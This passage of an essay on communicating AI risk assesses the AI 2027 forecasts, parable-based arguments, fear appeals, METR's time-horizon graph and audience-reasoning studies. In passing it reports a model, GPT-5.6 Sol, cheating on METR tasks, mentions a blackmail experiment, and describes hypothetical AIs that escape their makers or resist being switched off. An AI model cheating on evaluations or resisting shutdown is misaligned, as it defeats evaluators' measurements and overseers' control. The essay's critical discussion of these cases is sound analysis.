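Readers can test a scenario with dates and numbers more easily than a vague warning. The AI Futures Project checked its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so ten months in the scenario had taken about fifteen in reality. The table gives some of the predictions it graded.

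| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion as of October 2025 |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was nearer zero to two months |

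The overall score depended on how the authors combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so the authors preferred to average the categories. They also graded themselves, which can lead to leniency, but the predictions were specific enough for other people to dispute the marks. One reader asked how the authors could say that the leading company was up to two months ahead without saying which company it was.

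The organisation's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent and used 75 per cent for its forecasts. Some of the increase may come from no longer grading older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The organisation also admitted some clear failures. In the scenario, China brought its AI companies together under state direction by the middle of 2026, but this had not happened as far as the organisation could tell. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in people's minds, at least according to the survey chosen to measure it.

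"AI 2027" got dates and revenues roughly right, which is impressive but is little evidence for the part of the story that frightens people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about what AI systems actually aim at in the same way. A company's revenue could match the scenario every year while its AI remained perfectly obedient. If Nora tells an audience that "AI 2027" has been about 75 per cent right, she misstates what the number means and encourages them to trust the ending because the earlier chapters were roughly accurate.

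Writing a scenario can also help its authors think. Kokotajlo told Sun that a player in one exercise suggested using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. The players realised that two rival governments could use them to check each other's compliance with a treaty, and that a president could use them to test the loyalty of his own staff. The exercise isn't evidence that such lie detectors will exist, but it gave the authors a possibility they hadn't considered. Readers can benefit in the same way if they treat a scenario's details as points to argue about. Kokotajlo's team hoped they would, and held a contest for alternative scenarios, but received only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

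### Parables in place of evidence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that anyone who builds an AI much more capable than people, using anything like current methods, will cause human extinction. Most chapters open with a parable, and one of the book's three parts is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from its makers and eventually destroys humanity.

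Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the stories take the place of evidence. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the dispute. They open by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they counted about 800 words of conversation between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but found almost no research on real systems. They also say that a parable is hard to answer because its authors never have to state their premises.

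Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this complaint in advance in their book. They don't present Sable as a forecast, and they argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it isn't. For example, we know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water even though we can't predict where each molecule will go. They also give real cases in the book's online appendix, including the blackmail experiment and a chatbot that praised Hitler. But they think we can learn little from today's chatbots about what a more capable AI would want, because developers have trained them to sound friendly whatever is going on inside.

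The ice cube example illustrates the kind of claim they are making but doesn't support it. Like the comparison with a plane, it relies on a long record of similar cases, and superhuman AI has none. In the book, their confidence rests largely on a comparison with evolution, which shaped people to have children but left them with a taste for ice cream and contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that this comparison is weak too, because training adjusts an AI's whole network directly, while evolution could only adjust genes.

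But Barnett and colleagues use analogies too. They compare suspecting a friendly AI of hidden motives to suspecting a colleague who brings in biscuits of trying to poison the office. The comparison is funny and makes the suspicion seem absurd, but it has the same weakness as the ice cube analogy, because we have all met many harmless colleagues but have no experience with AI systems that could get away with harming us.

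Their criticism is strongest against the book's certainty. A parable can show that an idea makes sense, and may be the quickest way to explain an unfamiliar one, but it can't show that something will happen every time. The criticism is weaker against someone like Nora, who puts the chance at one in ten. Several commenters also objected that an argument about systems nobody has built has to rely partly on reasoning, and that an AI wouldn't need an alien mind to be dangerous, since an ordinary selfish human with that much power would be too.

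A simple way to judge any such story is to remove it and see what is left. "AI 2027" would still have separate forecasts of computing power, timing and the goals an AI might have, although at least one of the forecasting graphs contained an error. The book would still have an argument about how training works if the Sable story were removed, but if its other parables were removed too, that argument would rest on much less evidence than the book's title suggests.

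### Fear

Frightening people about a danger often persuades them to act on it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. Messages designed to frighten had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, of about 0.29 standard deviations. If both groups' attitudes followed a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message would score higher than about 61 per cent of those who saw a milder one or none. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the threat, and when it asked them to act once rather than repeatedly. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear made people do the opposite of what the message recommended.

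Most of these messages were about risks such as smoking or vaccine-preventable disease, where people can protect themselves. Individuals can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe in the same way. Nora can ask people to write to their representatives, but saying that their letters would keep their children safe would be an exaggeration. Many advocates therefore have to choose between frightening people while leaving them little to do and giving them false hope. An honest version of Nora's request is less stirring: "One letter won't change much, but representatives do notice when hundreds of people write about the same thing."

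Climate change is a closer comparison, because individuals can do little about it alone. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The message that presented frightening facts about the effects of climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by about 12 per cent. Other messages were better at increasing belief in climate change and support for climate policies, but even the most effective increased each by less than 3 per cent.

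The researchers also gave participants a tedious task, and paid for a real tree for each page of numbers they checked. None of the 11 messages made people check more pages, and several made them check fewer. The frightening message was one of these, even though it made people more willing to pass on a message, which takes seconds.

People tend to drop qualifications when they pass a message on, as they did when retelling the blackmail experiment. Advocates for AI safety might still want the extra sharing, but the version of a frightening claim that reaches the most people may be the least accurate.

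### When a story does no harm

A disclaimer at the start is probably not enough. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they held beliefs that fitted the story, for instance about how dangerous such patients are. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference.

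Telling a second story may work better. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who had explained why one outcome might happen became less biased towards it if they also explained how things could turn out differently. This suggests that including an ending in which people keep control was a good choice in "AI 2027", though it only helps those who read both endings. An advocate with time for only one story could at least ask the audience how somebody might have prevented the disaster.

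The speaker should also choose an accurate cause for the disaster, even if another would be more dramatic. In one online discussion about explaining AI risk, a commenter suggested that people find it more natural for greed and fear to ruin a society than for a society to fail because a technical problem was too hard. That may well be true, but an audience that hears only about greed will conclude that a company run by decent people is safe. If Nora thinks well-meaning developers could also cause the catastrophe, her story should include some.

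Finally, the most memorable part of the story should be something the speaker would defend. Nora could replace the plague with a scene she thinks more likely, in which officials discover that they can no longer switch off a system that runs the power grid, and then say, "It almost certainly won't happen in exactly this way. I think there's about a one in ten chance that we lose control somehow, and I'll explain why." If she does explain why, listeners will have more than the scene to remember, and will still have her reasons if they forget it.

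## When a graph or picture misleads and when it is harmless

A picture drawn to scale looks less impressive when the number behind it is smaller, whereas a frightening scene looks the same whether its chance of happening is one in ten or one in a million. This difference is a reason to take seriously the 2022 post's claim that visualisations are "pretty harmless", although the post gives no argument for it.

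### The mistake a picture can correct

In the best-known demonstration of scope insensitivity, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People asked about 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those asked about 20,000 offered $78, and those asked about 200,000 offered $88. Nobody could be expected to pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, but the offers hardly rose at all.

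People may misjudge very large numbers partly because of the words for them. David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place numbers on a line, such as one from a thousand to a billion. A million belongs about a thousandth of the way along that line. Roughly half of the participants placed numbers more or less correctly, but nearly all the rest put a million close to the middle, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were evenly spaced.

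A drawing can correct a viewer's mistake about a ratio, such as thinking that a million is halfway to a billion. If a line one millimetre long stands for a million people, the line for a billion people must be one metre long, and nobody who sees both lines will still make that mistake.

This defence only covers pictures that leave the viewer with a more accurate belief than before, so it comes with conditions:

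- The quantity is real, or the viewer can see the assumptions behind it. Otherwise the picture gives people an exact impression of something made up.
- Sizes on the page match sizes in the world.
- The viewer can see how uncertain the quantity is. A bar looks equally solid whether somebody counted what it shows or guessed.
- The viewer draws the conclusion the picture supports and no larger one.

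Experiments confirm that getting the sizes wrong misleads people. Anshul Pandey and colleagues (2015) showed about 330 online workers charts about matters such as access to drinking water in invented towns. Some saw an honest chart, and others saw the same data with one of four distortions: a bar chart whose axis didn't start at zero, circles whose areas exaggerated the difference, a stretched line graph, or a graph with its vertical axis upside down. The first three distortions changed how large people rated a difference on a five-point scale. The upside-down axis was more misleading, because most people who saw it mistook an improvement for a decline, or the reverse, while nearly everyone read the ordinary version correctly.

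Warning readers about a misleading chart doesn't fully prevent it from misleading them. In five studies by Brenda Yang and colleagues (2021), 83.5 per cent of participants judged differences to be larger when a bar chart's axis didn't start at zero. The effect persisted after the researchers explained how such charts mislead, and even PhD students in quantitative subjects were susceptible. An advocate therefore can't draw a misleading chart and rely on the caption to correct it.

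### A hundred trillion births

The post's author recommended a picture from Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022). In it, Max Roser draws the 7.95 billion people then alive as one small triangle and adds identical triangles for everyone who might be born later. These fill 200 rows and represent 100 trillion births.

Roser derives the number from how long a typical mammal species lasts, which is about a million years. People have been around for 200,000 years, which leaves 800,000. He assumes the population settles at 11 billion and the average person lives 88 years. Dividing 800,000 by 88 and multiplying by 11 billion gives 100 trillion people.

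He also explains how to change the scenario. With a population of one billion, there would be only 9.1 trillion births. If humanity survives as long as the Earth stays habitable, roughly a billion years, there would be 125 quadrillion, more than a thousand times as many as in the picture. He writes that the scenario "is not a prediction", and his subtitle begins "If we manage to avoid a large catastrophe".

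So the picture shows how many people would be born if humanity lasted 800,000 years, and people who argue about AI risk disagree about whether it will. Suppose humanity faced a one in ten chance of extinction every century. It would then survive nine more centuries on average, and at Roser's assumed 12.5 billion births per century, about 110 billion more people would be born. That is close to Roser's count of the people who have already lived and died, and the picture shows nearly 900 times as many. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting 800,000 years, the risk would have to average about 1 in 11,500 per century.

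The triangles are still a fair drawing of what is at stake if the danger is high now and will almost vanish once people survive the next century or two. But that belief needs its own argument, and a viewer amazed by the triangles may not notice that the argument is missing. The picture also doesn't show whether it is bad that possible people never exist, which philosophers dispute, or how likely AI is to prevent them from existing.

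The post's author kept the picture on a phone, where it can mislead because the assumptions are no longer a few lines away, as they are in the article, and the person showing it has to supply them. Nora could say, "This is how many people there could be if we last as long as a typical mammal. It isn't a forecast, and it doesn't tell you how dangerous AI is." The picture would still be useful for showing her listener how much larger a trillion is than a billion.

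### How long a task an AI can complete

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, publishes probably the best-known graph of AI progress. Each dot is an AI model. The horizontal axis shows when the model came out, and the vertical axis shows its "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not the time the AI takes.

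METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and either times people doing them or estimates how long they would take. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

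A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. A second parameter, β, describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Those figures are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, so "it can do 12-hour tasks" and "it can do one-hour tasks fairly reliably" describe the same model.

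METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so going from one hour to two takes up as much space as going from eight to sixteen. The table shows four of METR's estimates on a graph 12 centimetres tall, including the 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited in *How to game the METR plot* and METR's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis starting at one minute |
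|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 1.0 cm | 7.4 cm |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 2.7 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4.8 cm | 10.3 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 12.0 cm | 12.0 cm |

The linear and logarithmic versions of the graph are both accurate, but growth looks explosive on the first and gradual on the second. If horizons double at a steady rate, a logarithmic axis shows a straight line, which makes it the right choice for judging whether progress is speeding up. A linear axis is poor for that purpose because each doubling adds as much height as everything before it, so steady doubling looks explosive wherever the graph stops.

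Many people can't read a logarithmic axis. Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 people in the United States a graph of COVID-19 deaths, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84 per cent of those who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group was about as confident as the linear group but made less accurate predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. In a Canadian study, Semra Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement, so misreading a graph doesn't always change which policies people support.

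METR's graph therefore conveys sizes accurately only to viewers who understand the axis. Showing a general audience both versions and saying the trend aloud would help. One of the original researchers, writing for METR (2026), puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six or seven months, but reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months.

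### How precise the dots are

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, wide enough to include the estimates for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6. The METR author had "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks, but he still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

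The intervals are wide largely because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the graph's progress during 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. METR has since enlarged the collection, but by March 2026 it still had no task longer than 30 hours.

Choices in the analysis also affect the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. It then tested alternative choices on Opus 4.6. Leaving out tasks whose details were public cut the model's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR also tried treating the model as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve was steeper without a few odd failures on easy tasks. METR concluded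 that most reasonable alternatives give results within the published intervals, which is reassuring about the intervals and a reason to keep them in the graph.

The model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little a single dot can mean. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that it cheated on tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

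| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 a robust measurement. R&D World reports that the interval around the middle figure stretched from 13 hours to 11,400, more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. A campaigner could plot the highest figure and a sceptic the lowest, and each could cite METR truthfully. Leaving the model off the graph, or plotting all three figures with an explanation, would be more honest.

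### What people took the graph to mean

Even careful viewers of METR's graph may conclude too much from it. The METR author listed several common misreadings in January 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted the author's colleague Sydney Von Arx as complaining that people were "reading too much into the graph".

The most common misreading is that the horizon is how long an AI can work by itself. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it doesn't measure continuous running time. An AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. Another misreading is that people can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that reliability because it would need hundreds of varied tasks of each length.

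People also apply the graph to work it never covered. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had turned a result about software into one about tasks in general. The METR author agrees that the difference matters. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, many readers thought the original paper predicted that much of the economy would be automated within five years, which it did not.

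Some software tasks also resemble real work more than others. METR's researchers scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date, but the objection to the choice of headline still stands because a graph of the messier tasks would have attracted far less attention.

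METR's author still defends the main conclusion about the slope. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a factor-of-two error in any one dot hardly changes the overall trend. That seems right. METR's graph is good evidence that AI systems have rapidly become able to do longer software tasks, but weak evidence about any particular model. It doesn't show what an AI would aim at, so an advocate who uses it to argue for catastrophic risk has to make the rest of the argument separately. Nora might say, "Each dot shows how long a person would take to do a software job that an AI gets right half the time. The trend is steep, but any single dot could easily be off by a factor of two."

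### The curve in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" forecast that an AI better than the best human programmers would arrive in early 2027. A note on the scenario's website explained why, beside a graph of the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success. The graph's curve passed through METR's data points and continued beyond them, bending sharply upwards. By March 2027 it reached tasks that take a skilled person years.

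In June 2025 the computational physicist and blogger titotal (2025) asked, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, where the curve had come from. Eli Lifland, who had built much of the team's forecasting model, confirmed that the model had not produced the curve, and said that the curve was "meant to give a rough sense" of it. The graph also had smaller faults. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out the two earliest AI models, whose inclusion would have made the curve fit less well. A caption on a later version said that each doubling of the horizon got 15 per cent easier, but the forecasting model used 10 per cent.

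In the model's fastest-growing version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The times (4.5 months, 4.05, about 3.6 and so on) never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into that period and the horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 15 per cent less time, this happens after 30 months. The date is the same wherever the curve starts, even if today's AI could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. The model assigned growth of this kind less than an even chance, and its simulation switched to another method before the horizon became infinite, but a viewer could not see any of this in the picture.

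Titotal also drew two curves through METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, yet by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This divergence matters more than any of the errors, because people judge such a graph by how closely the curve follows the dots, and a close fit is very weak evidence of where the curve goes next. The authors agreed, and wrote that this part of the critique would have suited their own blog.

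In its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project apologised for the graph and admitted another fault it had found itself. A programming error had given the curve the wrong shape, and the curve lay at the edge of what the model's own simulations produced. The group said it should have plotted a curve from the model or made clear that it hadn't, and that Lifland had meant to replace the original but ran out of time before the deadline.

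They also thought titotal exaggerated the problem, because they had never presented the graph as the model's output and most people who saw it on social media had never heard of the model. Those viewers took it to show the path of progress in the story, as the authors intended. That is a fair reply about casual viewers, but it doesn't help people who read the graph next to an explanation of the forecast.

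The other reason concerned new results. When OpenAI released new models in 2025, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that they landed close to the published curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. The forecasters replied that their model's central path was lower than that curve in 2025, so using it would have made the new results look like stronger evidence of rapid progress. They were right about the direction, but viewers also concluded that the forecasters had predicted the results accurately. Results on the published curve were above the model's central path, so they were evidence of fast progress but didn't show that the model was accurate.

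The authors paid titotal $500 and replaced the graph with one that shows paths from the model alongside the original curve, with a note that they had edited it. They also added a note to the website that their median dates had been later than 2027. In response to titotal and another critic, they corrected the model, which moved its median date for superhuman programming from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The chance of it happening by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

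They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated over this when he first replied to critics online, because he worried that people unused to such forecasts would conclude that this one was useless, when he thought it was quite informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. One critic answered that leaving out the disclaimer had invited takedowns like titotal's, which could hurt the forecast's persuasiveness more than a plain statement would have.

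Other commentators defended the project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that graphs match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted that the public curve didn't match the simulations but argued that a flawed model can still be useful. Both may be right about the model, but a graph that people mistake for the model's output is a separate problem, which a better model would not have fixed.

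### How harmless the three pictures are

| Picture | Real quantity, or visible assumptions | Sizes match | Visible uncertainty | No larger conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data's triangles | Yes, with the article | Yes | Only in the text | Doubtful, if viewers take it as a forecast |
| METR's graph | Yes, for software tasks | Yes, for people who can read the axis | Yes, if the intervals stay on | Often not |
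| The original "AI 2027" graph | No | No | No | No |
| The revised "AI 2027" graph | Mostly, with the written forecast | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |

The original "AI 2027" graph is the only one that misleads even when readers see it in context. The triangles and METR's graph mostly mislead when somebody copies them without the text or the error bars, which is how most people see them. An advocate who shares a picture can avoid much of this by putting the main assumption and the range inside the image, where they are harder to crop out.

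The claim that visualisations are harmless holds best for pictures that only compare sizes, and it gets weaker as a picture includes more of the future. Viewers can check a drawing of a million beside a billion with a ruler, but they have no similar way to check the predicted part of a graph, which is usually the part the speaker wants them to look at.

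## Measuring whether an audience reasons better or worse

Researchers can't check the predicted part of a graph against data, but they can test how well people reason after looking at it. Most experiments on messages about AI have recorded how worried people were afterwards, or which message they found most compelling. Neither measure shows whether the message made anyone reason worse.

### Four things that can get worse

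"Worsened epistemics" can mean at least four things, and each is measurable.

| What gets worse | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | Ask questions that have known answers, or will soon have them, and score the replies |
| Confidence, when it outruns the evidence | Ask for ranges that people are 90 per cent sure of, and count how many contain the right answer |
| Ability to tell good arguments from bad | Give some people a sound argument and others a broken one for the same conclusion, and compare how far each group moves |
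| Openness to correction | Tell people that something they heard was false, and see whether they move back |

A common way to score a probability is to square the gap between it and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who gave 90 per cent to an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, and somebody who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.25. Nobody can yet use this method to score estimates of AI catastrophe this century, so a researcher would have to ask about related matters, such as what share of AI researchers see at least a one in ten chance of extinction. Ranges are simpler to score. If a listener gives 20 ranges and is 90 per cent sure of each, about 18 should contain the right answer.

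A survey of whether people became more concerned measures none of these things. Suppose one audience hears a talk by Nora and another watches a film clip, and the average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 2 to 10 per cent in both. Nora's listeners can explain why a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off, and would lower their estimates if a critic found a mistake in the explanation. The film's viewers remember only a frightening robot. The survey would give both sessions the same score. It would also count Nora's talk as a failure if her listeners arrived afraid of robots, understood her argument and went home less worried.

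### Whether sound argument favours the true side

Scott Alexander, who later worked on "AI 2027", proposed judging a method of persuasion by whom it helps. His essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017) responds to an article in which the journalist Tim Harford complained that facts are "toothless" against bold, memorable lies (quoted in Slate Star Codex Podcast, 2020).

Alexander replied that logical debate has one advantage over rhetoric, storytelling and violence, which serve anybody equally well. In a debate, the side that is right should be able to produce stronger evidence and cite more experts. He therefore called debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that works better for true claims than for false ones. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* also quotes his proviso that the advantage holds in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. He admitted that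 such conditions might never occur.

The idea is attractive because, unlike the rule of Bayesian honesty, it protects audiences from sincere mistakes. If Victor used only asymmetric methods, he would be less likely to persuade his audience if he were wrong about the catastrophe.

Ordinary people may not be able to supply the conditions. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander himself describes reading a crank's history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttal obviously correct, and the reply to the rebuttal too.

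In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to a fact-check, so the model arguing against was nearly always on the true side. The table shows how far belief moved in the first three experiments, in points out of 100.

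| AI model and its instructions | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, free to lie | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the AI could lie, arguing against the conspiracy theory was not clearly more persuasive on average than arguing for it. Large shifts in belief were a little more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people then moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. People were also poor judges of the quality of the arguments. In the first two experiments they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger, although in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, a combined rating of the AI was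 higher when it argued against the conspiracy.

Telling the AI to be accurate gave the true side a large advantage, partly because the AI sometimes changed sides. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. When it followed its instructions, the true side's advantage was only about three points.

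So the truth won when the speaker followed a rule, and the audience's ability to spot lies contributed very little. This gives little reason to hope that open debate alone will sort out who is right about AI, but an honest advocate like Nora can still follow the rule whatever her opponents do. The rule isn't enough, because even when told to be accurate, the AI raised belief in mostly false theories by nearly five points, often by arranging true facts to suggest something untrue.

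The participants responded well to correction. After the AI promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, and in the first experiment belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below its original level. However, the correction came immediately, and a campaigner's audience seldom gets one.

### Testing arguments about AI risk on the public

In September 2024, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* described four small polls that tested arguments for AI risk on the American public. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts were arguments that AI was dangerous. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others,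 as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

In the first poll, of about 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main poll, of 500 people, AI Impacts left out the counterarguments. This time 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

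That is a small effect. If the texts had not affected which way people changed their estimates, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would still occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen. Some of the changes were probably also accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, which AI Impacts attributed to the difficulty of selecting the same number twice.

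Respondents rated the text about music third most compelling, which AI Impacts called a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can recognise an argument as better than random noise. But the same text ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates of the chance of catastrophe, roughly where a text unrelated to AI risk should rank, and the arguments that AI Impacts considered weakest also did badly on that measure. Respondents may have meant that the text made a compelling case about music. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero, so perhaps nobody should rely on the ratings at all.

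The polls can't show how well people distinguish between the arguments, because each text in the main poll had only about 45 readers. At the average rates, nine readers would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them. Replacing two or three readers with other people could have changed the ranking.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates often use it. One reader of the results noticed a likely reason. Respondents read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but their own initial estimates had a median of 11 per cent and a mean of 24. Somebody who says 11 per cent and then learns that experts say 5 has a good reason to lower their estimate. People may therefore have reasoned rather well about the least successful argument.

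The effect of the counterarguments is also hard to judge. Nobody knows the true probability, so a fall in the estimates isn't a failure, and the people who saw both sides had more information. The same reader found it embarrassing that a list of counterarguments could reverse the result, and suggested printing a reply under each one. Researchers on two-sided messages have studied this format in other fields.

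### Confidence after the Harvard event

The event at Harvard in March 2026 shifted people's views much further. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper about the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

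The mean estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. (The median rose by 20 points, but this was a move of one range among the seven that respondents could choose from.) The change depended heavily on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Mean change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
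| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes entirely from two people, so it may mean nothing. The overall pattern is clearer. Before the event, how much people knew made no significant difference to their estimates, but afterwards the people who knew less tended to be more worried. Newcomers had the most to learn but were also the least equipped to notice a weak step in the argument, and either could explain the pattern equally well. If the best-informed people were the best judges, the newcomers' estimates had moved away from those of the best judges.

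Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people with little prior familiarity. People whose estimates went up also tended to gain confidence, though the correlation was weak (0.29). Kestin and Soares read this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs and gained a sense of clarity.

Greater confidence is poor evidence that an audience is reasoning better. People who follow a good argument may become more confident, but so may people who enjoyed a fluent speaker and couldn't repeat the argument. Learning can also make people less confident. A newcomer who discovers that specialists' estimates run from under 1 per cent to over 90 might sensibly become less sure of their own. The surveys had questions about risk, confidence, priorities, occupation and familiarity, but none about what the argument was. The paper acknowledges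 that people who had just heard such a talk might have felt pressure to report higher estimates.

An earlier study that Kestin worked on showed how badly a feeling of understanding can mislead. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary lectures with active teaching in Harvard physics courses. Students at the lectures felt that they had learned more than the actively taught students did, but they had learned less. Louis Deslauriers told Harvard Gazette (2019) that learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". A repeat the following semester gave the same result, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

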